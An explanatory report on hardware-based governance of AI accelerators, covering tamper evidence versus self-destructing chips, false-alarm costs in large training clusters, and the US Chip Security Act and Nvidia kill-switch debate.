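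Versal chips are also much less powerful than data-centre accelerators. The fastest protected model performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of the 1,980 trillion that Petrie and Aarne give for an H100. Each protected model has an unprotected version that fits the same socket, and Sugue reports that customers can develop on the unprotected version and switch later with little effort. This suggests that a manufacturer can add such a layer without redesigning everything around it. But if an accelerator maker sold both versions, smugglers would look for the unprotected one.

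Protecting the back of the chip does not stop attacks through the power supply. The new chips have an extra detector for voltage disturbances, including those on two supply lines at once. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists existing Versal chips among the products AMD was still checking for vulnerability to an attack that lowers the supply voltage. Nobody outside AMD can test the protected versions until the company ships samples.

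### Self-destruction or inspection

Ansari thinks designers should give up on making governance hardware tamper-proof and aim instead for tamper evidence backed by inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. The agency uses seals, cameras and visits so that if a government diverts uranium, others will find out in time to react, rather than trying to make the uranium destroy itself.

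Inspection has a statistical advantage, because it can succeed with imperfect seals. Suppose an owner has altered 500 of 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors recognise an altered one only half the time. If they examine 100 at random, the chance that they find nothing is about

(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^100 ≈ 8%

An owner who altered every chip would almost certainly be caught. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about Cold War seals. Researchers have apparently defeated some of them, but doing so across much of a data centre without anybody noticing would be difficult. Disablement doesn't benefit from scale in this way, because each enclosure has to stop its own attacker.

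Detection deters only an owner who would lose by being caught. Petrie and colleagues built a simple model of when a treaty between states would hold without enforcement. They found it stable if detection came early enough to limit a cheat's chance of winning an AI race to 75%, if the states put the risk of catastrophe in such a race at 10% or more, and if they did not value winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If keeping the treaty is worth 1, and losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing, then cheating is worth

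0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

so a state would be almost indifferent between cheating and complying. Faster detection would make cheating less attractive, but a state that thought winning was worth three times as much as peace would still cheat.

The two positions overlap. Ansari would still use sealed guarantee processors where an agreement needed high assurance, and Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. Petrie and Aarne's development plan also starts with tamper evidence, which they think a team could adapt for data centres with two to ten person-years of work and deploy within one to three years. They leave enclosures that could withstand an openly hostile state to a possible separate project. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether this is feasible.

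Ansari's standard seems the better starting point for treaties, because inspectors can use it soon and breaking a seal does not destroy the accelerator. It does little for export control, because inspectors cannot examine a smuggled chip they cannot find, and a smuggler has no reputation as a treaty partner to protect. An expiring licence could stop a smuggled chip from working, provided the smuggler could not open the chip and disable its licence counter. Destroying the chip when someone tries to open it would therefore be worthwhile even if a state could eventually get around this protection, as long as each attempt ruined enough accelerators to make the method expensive to repeat.

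## False alarms in a large training cluster

Making accelerators destroy themselves when somebody opens them is a reasonable deterrent only if they rarely do so by mistake. If each chip's tamper sensor gave one false alarm per century on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly three a day, although the owner of a single chip would probably never see one.

### How often accelerators already fail

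Companies that train large models deal with hardware faults all the time, and their records show how much disruption a cluster can absorb. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on one of its models, counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. That is one about every three hours, or

419 ÷ (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.17 per accelerator per year

The total includes interruptions from software bugs and network faults. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the interruptions, or about 0.10 per GPU per year.

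Newer clusters have broadly similar failure rates. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's rates as 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a run on about 32,000 GPUs, and one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

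| Source of the rate | Failures per accelerator per year | Time between failures in a cluster of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 0.17 | 30 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 0.22 | 23 minutes |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 0.10, if each server holds eight | 50 minutes |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 0.29 | 18 minutes |

Meta's two newer rates differ by a factor of nearly three, and it is unclear why. At either rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would fail many times a day even without tamper sensors. Its network cables alone could cause that many failures. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of that size would have its first failure within half an hour.

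### Why one stopped chip can interrupt a whole run

Companies usually train large models synchronously. Each accelerator works on its share of the data, then all of them combine their results and update the model before starting the next step. At Meta a step takes about 20 seconds. If one chip stops, the others wait for results that never arrive.

To recover, the operators replace the failed machine, reconnect all the accelerators and reload the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. The work done since that checkpoint is lost. Reconnecting takes longer in bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000, where the whole recovery took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery would leave 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

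Meta divided the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the others continue. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the useful time to 80%.

A chip that stopped because of a false alarm, a licence outage or a faulty security block would disrupt training in the same way as a broken one.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose that each of 100,000 accelerators has one false alarm per century, that intruders open ten accelerators a year, and that the sensors detect 95% of intrusions. All three rates are invented. In an average year there would be

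100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 false alarms

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms

9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9% of alarms that are real

Intrusions are so rare that more than 99% of the alarms would be false, even though the sensors detect almost every intrusion. Detecting every one would raise the share of real alarms only to 1%.

For half the alarms to be real, each chip could average only one false alarm in about 10,500 years. A manufacturer would have to run about 32,000 sensors for a year without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that they were that reliable.

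The "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne suggest has a similar problem, because a broken accelerator stops sending it just as a tampered one does. If failures occurred at the Llama 3 rate and a tenth of them stopped a chip's signal, investigators would have about 1,700 missing signals to look into each year, in addition to the tamper alarms.

### What each response would cost

The cost of a false alarm depends on how the chip responds. The table assumes an hour of one accelerator's time is worth $2, a chip costs $30,000 and every alarm stalls the whole cluster for 10 minutes. A halted chip takes its eight-chip server out of use for three days while somebody re-authorises the chip, and a spare server takes over. The last column covers a cooling fault that triggers alarms on 10,000 chips at once, assuming the other 90,000 can carry on without them.

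| Response | One chip has a false alarm | 10,000 chips have one together |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at once | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Halt until re-authorised | $34,500 | $1.5 million |
| Permanent destruction | $63,000 | $300 million |

Destroying a single chip after a false alarm costs only about twice as much as restarting it, because the stall wastes more than 16,000 accelerator-hours either way. With Meta's shorter stall of 3 minutes, destroying the chip would cost four times as much as restarting it.

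A thousand destroyed chips a year would be 1% of the fleet. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, so an owner might barely notice the extra losses, although technicians can repair many ordinary failures. A regulator would find the losses harder to defend, because for every intruder it stopped, the system would destroy about 105 chips that nobody had tampered with, worth $3.2 million in total.

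The responses differ far more when many chips have false alarms at once. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster's time is worth $1.75 billion a year. Suppose its owner will accept losing 1% of that, the low end of what Petrie and Aarne guess owners would consider a significant cost. The cluster could then have more than 500 mass false alarms a year if the chips restarted, about 12 a year if they halted, and only one every 17 years if they destroyed themselves.

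Mass false alarms are a realistic worry because accelerators in a cluster share cooling and power, and their workloads change together. During Llama 3 training, midday heat changed the whole cluster's speed by 1–2%. When tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts. If tamper sensors accept too narrow a range of temperatures or voltages, thousands of chips could raise false alarms at once.

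### An experiment on a running server

Companies do most of the research on tamper sensors and publish little of it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) is an exception. The researchers put two antennas inside a metal case and sent radio waves between 2 and 9 gigahertz from one to the other. The waves bounce off everything inside, so the received signal serves as a fingerprint of the interior. The system compares each new reading with a stored one and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

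In the main test, a robot repeatedly lowered a metal needle, 1 millimetre thick, 40 millimetres into a working Dell server through holes in the lid. Over ten days of testing, the processors cycled between idle and full load about every three hours. The team set the threshold just high enough that no reading taken without the needle set off the alarm. The system then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions (97–99%). With radio chips that cost less than $5, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions (77–92%).

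Fans and heat interfered with the measurements. The readings jumped when the power-supply fans came on and again when the main fans did. They also rose and fell with the processors' load, which changed the processors' temperature by more than 20 °C. To compensate, the team took 300 readings under varying loads before the test and discarded the 30% of frequencies that had fluctuated most.

These are good detection rates for a working server, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about how rare false alarms would be. The team chose the threshold using the same ten days of readings, which guaranteed a false-alarm rate of zero. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be compatible with about 110 false alarms a year. The 117 positions were also all in the part of the case that the radio waves covered well. The server had 170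 usable holes, and most of the others were in an area where the system was largely insensitive.

In a later experiment, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues measured how a fan affected false alarms (*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, 2025). They used a desktop computer, a thinner needle that went half as deep, and a much narrower band of frequencies. They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors that could change how the waves bounced around inside the case.

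| Condition | Innocent readings that set off the alarm | Needle insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, reflectors tuned to cancel its effect | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, reflectors tuned, higher threshold | 0% | 23% |

With the fan, the plain system either raised constant false alarms or missed three-quarters of the insertions. Tuning the reflectors almost restored the original performance. But the 2.4% false-alarm rate applies to each reading, so a system that took one reading a minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day. Such a sensor would also be harder to use in an accelerator server, because the server gives off far more heat.

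### Requiring sensors to agree

One way to prevent false alarms is to respond only when two different sensors, such as a mesh and a radio, go off within a minute of each other. In the table, each sensor detects 95% of intrusions and has one false alarm per chip per year, a much higher rate than in the earlier example.

| What triggers the response | False alarms a year among 100,000 chips | Intrusions detected |
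|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone | 100,000 | 95% |
| Either of two sensors | 200,000 | 99.8% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.4 | 90% |
| Any two of three sensors | 1.1 | 99.3% |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms with little loss of detection, but only if the sensors' errors are independent. If just 1% of each sensor's false alarms had a cause that set off both, such as a failed fan, the cluster would again have about 1,000 false alarms a year. A designer should therefore choose sensors that respond to different things, and test them together under heat, vibration and power cuts.

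Requiring the sensors to agree also helps an attacker. If both must go off, the attacker only has to silence one, and the 90% in the table would fall sharply once somebody learned how. Petrie and Aarne want the opposite rule, in which any one of the sensors spread around the enclosure can trigger the response, so that no single part is worth targeting. This is safer against a hostile owner, but the false alarms from every sensor add up. The two-out-of-three rule is a reasonable compromise, since an attacker would have to silence two sensors.

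### Staged responses and grace periods

Data centres already match their response to the type of fault. Lablup's cluster retries automatically after an error confined to a program, but takes the machine out of service after a hardware error. A tamper system could likewise pause the chip when one sensor gave an odd reading, erase its keys when two did, and destroy it only if something broke through the mesh. IBM's cards similarly distinguish a reset from a permanent failure.

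If the early stages of a tamper response are mild, an attacker can practise on them. Each pause shows the attacker which actions the sensors detect, and the chip still works afterwards. The chip could limit this by recording each pause in one-way memory and refusing to run after the fifth until an inspector had examined it. But a faulty sensor would also use up the five pauses, and an honest owner's chip would then stop working until it was inspected.

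A grace period lets the chip keep working briefly after an alarm. In Meta's newer system, accelerators normally save a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a few minutes' warning could prevent the loss of up to half an hour of work across the cluster. A grace period is suitable when a licence expires, because the attacker gains only a little more computing time. After a breach of the enclosure, however, it might give the attacker enough time to disable the tamper response.

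Petrie and colleagues propose a much longer grace period for firmware. A chip would have to install an update every three months, for example, or stop working. Honest owners would have plenty of time to fix a failed update, but an attacker who knew of a flaw in the old version could exploit it for up to three months. Regulators could shorten the interval in an emergency.

### Spare machines and human review

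Operators of large clusters keep spare machines for ordinary failures. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, and *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on training another language model, describes four for 60. Spares in these proportions would easily cover false alarms that halted chips. With nearly three alarms a day and three days to re-authorise each chip, about eight servers out of 12,500 would be idle at any time.

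Spare servers could make an intrusion easier to overlook, though they don't make a chip easier to open. If training resumes within minutes on another server, nobody has an urgent reason to find out why the first one stopped.

A person could examine each alarm before the chip did anything irreversible. Reviewing 1,000 alarms at two hours each would take one full-time employee about a year, a small expense for a cluster worth billions. But this employee would see about 105 false alarms for every real one and might start approving restarts out of habit. An attacker could exploit that by making an intrusion look like a fan failure. Regulators could stage fake intrusions to check that reviewers caught them. Meta tested its fault-finding software in a similar way by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and the software identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

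The reviewer also couldn't work for an owner under suspicion, so some alarms would have to wait for an outsider. Review is far too slow to stop someone who is already drilling through the wall, so a chip would have to halt and erase its keys before waiting for a decision.

Faults tend to recur in the same machines, which is another reason to make the initial response reversible. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines. If false tamper alarms were equally concentrated, an owner could prevent many of them by replacing a few bad sensors. Those sensors would be much harder to find if each chip destroyed itself at its first alarm.

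### Setting off alarms on purpose

A tamper response that destroys chips also gives a saboteur a way to destroy them. A rival company, a hostile state or an angry employee could do this by setting off the sensors, without having to defeat them.

Staat and colleagues note that jamming their radio system would trigger the tamper response. This would give a saboteur the result they wanted, and if the response destroyed the accelerator, the owner would lose the hardware too. The researchers' conclusion that an attacker would gain nothing from jamming applies to a thief who wants the secrets inside.

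Anyone with physical access to a server can already destroy it, so a tamper response adds little risk for a single machine. The greater danger is that one person might trigger the response in thousands of chips at once, perhaps from another country. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the flexHEG tamper circuit to accept no remote commands, so that a hacker who took over the guarantee processor could not order the chip to destroy itself.

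This is a good rule, but remote sabotage is still possible because other people may control the conditions that the sensors respond to. A hacker who shut down the cooling could raise the temperature of a whole building. Software running on the accelerators can also change how much power they draw and heat they give off.

A designer can reduce this risk by setting the limits that trigger destruction well beyond anything the cooling system or software can cause. Having the chip shut down reversibly at a lower temperature, as IBM's cards do, would also help, since a chip that has stopped computing gives off much less heat. The safest choice would be to destroy the chip only when someone physically penetrates its enclosure, which a saboteur would have to do one enclosure at a time. An attacker could then try extreme heat or cold without losing the chip, so the chip would still have to erase its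 keys under those conditions.

The guarantee processor remains a target because it can stop the chip without destroying it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three from different manufacturers and following the majority, but note that a single compromised processor might then be used to sabotage the chip. Under a strict majority rule, the other two would outvote it, but if the chip halts whenever the processors disagree, the compromised one could stop it at will.

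Blocking remote commands also makes human review harder. A reviewer needs a way to send the chip a message to cancel a false alarm remotely, and an attacker who stole the reviewer's signing key could use it to cancel real alarms. The destructive circuit should therefore ignore cancellations as well as commands to fire, so nobody could cancel a false alarm once it had reached that circuit.

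## Who may switch chips off: Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

Both saboteurs and the authorizer could be a threat to the owner of a self-disabling accelerator. A government that signs operating licences could stop a foreign company's chips by refusing to sign any more. The United States does not currently have this power over the accelerators it exports. Congress has been working on a milder measure, a duty to find out whether anyone has smuggled them, but much of the argument over it has been about kill switches, mechanisms that let an outsider stop a chip remotely.

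### The bill and the H20 dispute

Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The bill would require the Commerce Department to set standards for "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips. The text released by the House Select Committee on China defined the term to cover any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", which is broad enough to include both an off-switch and a simple physical lock.

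China reacted before Congress had voted. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules and sold to Chinese customers. Washington had blocked those sales in April and agreed earlier in July to let them resume. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

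Nvidia replied publicly that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such features would be permanent flaws outside the owner's control and would help hackers. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes Nvidia's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

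No public evidence contradicts Nvidia's denial, but the denial gives foreign buyers limited reassurance. Nvidia has no practical way to prove that a chip has no backdoor, because tests can miss hidden changes, as the sabotaged random-number generator showed. Nvidia also signs the H100's firmware, so it could add a licence check to a later version, perhaps under orders from Washington. An owner who refused that update would also miss its security fixes.

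Nvidia's principle is also narrower than the slogan suggests, because the company evidently accepts some restrictions on what customers do with their chips. It sold cards with a mining limiter, though this was not a kill switch, since Nvidia announced the limit before the cards went on sale and could not trigger it remotely.

### Congress and Nvidia in 2026

In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later, on 26 March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said a country exporting advanced chips needed confidence that they would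 not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the original sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but reacted to the technical measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review.

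Foster wants the bill to pass and is not a neutral witness. The account is still plausible, because the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on H100s. This evidence concerns only checking where a chip is, and does not show that Nvidia could build an off-switch that could withstand a hostile owner.

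On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced its own requirement that cloud companies based outside the United States run Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reported the wider tightening of foreign sales that included this rule, in the week that Nvidia's chief executive was due before Congress. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company also created three senior posts for compliance and security.

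Nvidia had first offered this kind of monitoring as an option. In the dispute over kill switches, it had argued that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Customers have less control over the software if they must run it to buy chips. Still, the chips keep working whether the monitoring is on or off. Nvidia's obvious sanction is to refuse further sales, which would worry a cloud company that needs next year's accelerators, but a smuggler who already has the chips can ignore it.

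Meanwhile congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

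The bill is not yet law. The House's copy, House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still has a blank where the bill number goes. On 9 December, the South Korean newspaper 부산일보 reported in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) that the House could vote that week, after which the Senate would have to pass the bill and the president sign it. The newspaper also reported that the bill would require AI chips exported for data centres to have a security mechanism to verify that nobody had diverted them.

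### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, the lead sponsor in the House, had offered a detailed version as an amendment to the defence bill in June, House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators can rewrite such clauses, so the final law may differ from it. The amendment keeps the broad one-sentence definition of a chip security mechanism and adds examples:

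- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from an American-based company, or another organisation the Commerce Secretary trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that exchange signals between the chip and a trusted server;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

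The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are promises made by people and are unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce. Neither the audits nor the statements require any change to the chip.

The word "including" comes before these examples, so they do not exclude an off-switch. But the bill's main requirement is only to detect diversion. Within a year of enactment, exported chips must have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted them. A chip that reported its diversion and then kept training a model would comply.

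Under a clause near the end, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only within a permitted area. The clause means that Congress is not ordering the Secretary to require such mechanisms, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring them. The CAIS Action Fund therefore goes too far when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

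The difference could matter later, because the June text has a second stage. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary must assess possible improvements, including any suitable method for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. The Secretary may then require "enhanced" mechanisms. An operating licence is one way to prevent unauthorised use, so a future Secretary could try to require one under this provision. Chip makers would have a reasonable argument in court that the kill-switch clause shows Congress did not intend this. The text also leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers untouched, so it does not settle whether older law would allow such a demand.

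Any such requirement would be years away. Rehman (2026) found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 text extended the original deadlines, from 180 days to a year for the first mechanisms and from one year to two for the second assessment. The Secretary would then have up to two more years to act on the results. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until December 2030.

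The bill grew weaker again between March and June. The March version required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report tampering or a failed verification, while under the June version the rule "may include" one.

The second assessment must estimate what it would cost to tamper with the chips or get around their protections at scale, which is close to the cost per usable chip across a fleet. This part of the assessment is better designed than most existing certificates. The assessment must also consider whether each method would slow the chips down or introduce new vulnerabilities.

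### Whether a location check can disable a chip

Supporters of the bill often reply to Nvidia that a location check cannot act as a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund explains that the check would time a signal between the chip and a server to locate the chip to within about 50 miles. The software could not change the chip's performance, and a relocated chip would keep working as before.

This is right about the check by itself, which supplies only a trigger. But if chips already needed operating licences, an authorizer could easily add a response by refusing to renew the licence of any chip that failed the check or did not answer. Location checking would then become part of an off-switch without any change to the chips' software. This would not work on today's accelerators, because they need no licences.

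Connecting the two would also make the check's errors much more expensive. A signal in optical fibre covers about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond delay on a busy network can make a chip look 100 kilometres further away than it is. Suppose that a million exported chips each make one check a day and that one check in 100,000 fails for an innocent reason (both figures are invented). There would be 3,650 false alarms a year. Owners could cope if each one led to an email, but they would lose about $110 million a year if each one destroyed a $30,000 chip. The June text sensibly requires the reporting rule to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

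The CAIS Action Fund also says that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text would let the Secretary verify where a chip is and who owns it, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman would make this record compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. An authorizer would also need the record to decide whose licences to renew, so a foreign buyer who fears a later shut-off has some reason to object to it now.

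### The switch as a target for hackers

Nvidia's main objection is that hackers would target any built-in control. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, makes a similar argument about location checks, warning that they could compromise the systems the chips power in the United States and allied countries.

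The danger of an off-switch depends heavily on its type. With a stop command, anyone who stole the signing key could halt every chip that the message reached. With operating licences, a stolen key would only let the thief keep chips running. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to keep the authorizer offline until the owners' licences ran out. With licences of one or two weeks, the authorizer would have time to recover from most attacks. Petrie's security blocks give less protection, because they lose their allowance when the power goes off. An attacker who disrupted the authorizer and then cut the power to a data centre could stop its accelerators the same day.

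Nvidia is therefore right about stop commands, but its objection is weaker against licences and weakest against location checks. The CAIS Action Fund says these checks would use attestation features that accelerators already have and a software update that the owner controls. Any new code that processes outside messages can still contain mistakes, as the software on IBM's 4758 did.

Critics also see the Chip Security Act as a repeat of the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for law enforcement, which the government abandoned after a backlash. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper Chip needed special hardware, let the government read private messages and used secret algorithms, and that a location check does none of this. That reply works for location checks, but a compulsory off-switch would be more like the Clipper Chip, since it too would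 be hardware through which a government could act against the owner's wishes.

### Buyers who have other choices

The CAIS Action Fund quotes the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, as saying that tracking could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (November 2026) urged Congress to pass a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

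The H20 dispute partly supports this. A foreign regulator publicly questioned Nvidia's product because of features that American politicians had only proposed. But Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the summons served that aim whether or not the regulator believed the allegation. The response of buyers in countries without a rival chip industry would be a better test, but there is little evidence about it.

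Some arithmetic suggests how large the effect of an off-switch might be. Suppose that a company buys 10,000 accelerators for $300 million and sees a 2% chance each year that a political quarrel will cost it its licences. Over five years the chance is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If the chips have on average lost half their value by the time this happens, the expected loss is about $14 million, or 5% of the price. A buyer might accept that for a much better chip. A bank or hospital that depended on the cluster would worry more about the interruption than the hardware, and no discount would fully make up for it. A location check carries almost none of this risk, so it should affect sales much less.

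The CAIS Action Fund argues that American exports would suffer more without the requirements. If the government cannot tell where chips go, the group says, it has to restrict sales to every country with a smuggling problem, which gives those countries a reason to invest in Chinese technology. The June text lets the Secretary waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

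### Power over chips already sold

American officials can already block the sale of more accelerators to a country, but the ones it has bought keep working. An off-switch would let officials disable those chips too. If a country's companies ran their chips on two-week licences, its government would have about two weeks to give way in a dispute with Washington or find other chips.

China has the most obvious reason to fear this, but allies might object too. 부산일보 reports that the Dutch government has called another part of the defence package unacceptable because it would extend American controls on chip-making equipment beyond American borders. A government that objects to American limits on its companies' exports would presumably object even more to an American veto over its data centres. The newspaper also points out that the security requirement could apply to the Nvidia chips that South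 Korean companies buy.

The June text makes only a small concession to other countries' sovereignty. Commerce must explain in its proposed rules how the requirements would work in countries with their own laws on privacy or on keeping data within their borders. The Secretary must consult three other American departments and the public, but does not need any foreign government to agree.

### What supporters hope to gain

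The bill's sponsors present it partly as a way to sell more chips. According to a finding in the original Senate text, better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to international partners. The June text provides for a report in which Commerce may recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms, but it does not require anyone to loosen them.

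By contrast, 부산일보 reports that the defence bill would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The extra sales would therefore go mainly to countries that Washington trusts but where smugglers are active. In theory, an off-switch could justify sales to buyers Washington does not trust, because the switch could later disable their chips. But it would have to resist a state that owned thousands of the chips, and no one has yet demonstrated a switch that can.

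The second benefit is that stolen chips would be worth less. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and ran in one cluster, they could do 10^25 operations in about two days. A location check might have revealed that the chips were missing, and it would help investigators find the companies that had resold them, but it would not have slowed the chips down.

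An expiring licence would directly reduce the value of a stolen or smuggled chip. If a chip has a working life of five years but only two weeks left on its licence, it could do less than 1% of its lifetime work. For a chip that costs $30,000 new, those two weeks are worth about $230, so few smugglers would bother. The licence is a weaker deterrent if someone finds a way to unlock the chips. In the earlier example of a fleet of 10,000, the attack cost about $10,000 a chip, which would leave each stolen accelerator worth around two-thirds of its normal price.

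The case for location checks is fairly good on the evidence so far. They place little burden on honest owners, errors are easy to correct, and they make smuggling riskier for anyone subject to American law. The case for a compulsory off-switch is much weaker at present, because its benefits depend on hardware that nobody has tested, while foreign buyers would face the political risk as soon as the law passed.

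### Requiring several governments to agree

Taking the decision away from any single government could reduce that political risk. Splitting the authority between offices of the same government would do little for a foreign buyer. The Clipper Chip's designers, for example, divided each device's key between two US government agencies.

Petrie's idea of having several regulators sign each licence could serve this purpose. If the regulators came from different countries, no government could issue licences alone. Whether one government could stop the chips alone depends on how many signatures a licence needs. With n governments and k required signatures, the chips stop when n − k + 1 governments refuse to sign.

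| Rule for a valid licence | Governments that can keep chips running | Governments that can stop them by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Any four of five | 4 | 2 |
| Any three of five | 3 | 3 |

Requiring every government to approve a licence would let any one of them disable the chips by refusing. If a single government's approval were enough, each could license its own companies' chips indefinitely, and the agreement would restrain nobody.

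The same reasoning shows how many members a scheme needs. To stop c governments from colluding to license chips that ought to stop, k must be at least c + 1. To keep chips running when b governments refuse to sign for political reasons, n − b must be at least k. Together these give

n ≥ b + c + 1

Three governments are therefore enough to guard against one of each, if any two can decide. Guarding against two of each takes five governments, any three of which can decide. Close allies would have to count as one government, so a scheme with the United States, Britain and China would not reassure China if it expected Britain always to vote with the United States.

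Shared licensing would also fail if one government could change the chip's firmware. Nvidia signs the firmware for its accelerators and must obey American law. Under Petrie's firmware design, the US government could order the company to release an update that replaced the shared licence key with an American one, and any owner who installed it would then depend on the United States alone for licences. The governments would therefore also have to approve firmware jointly, including urgent security fixes. Petrie's later security blocks avoid this problem in finished chips, because their key is in memory that no update can alter. The governments would still have to check that each new generation of chips contained the right key before it left the factory.
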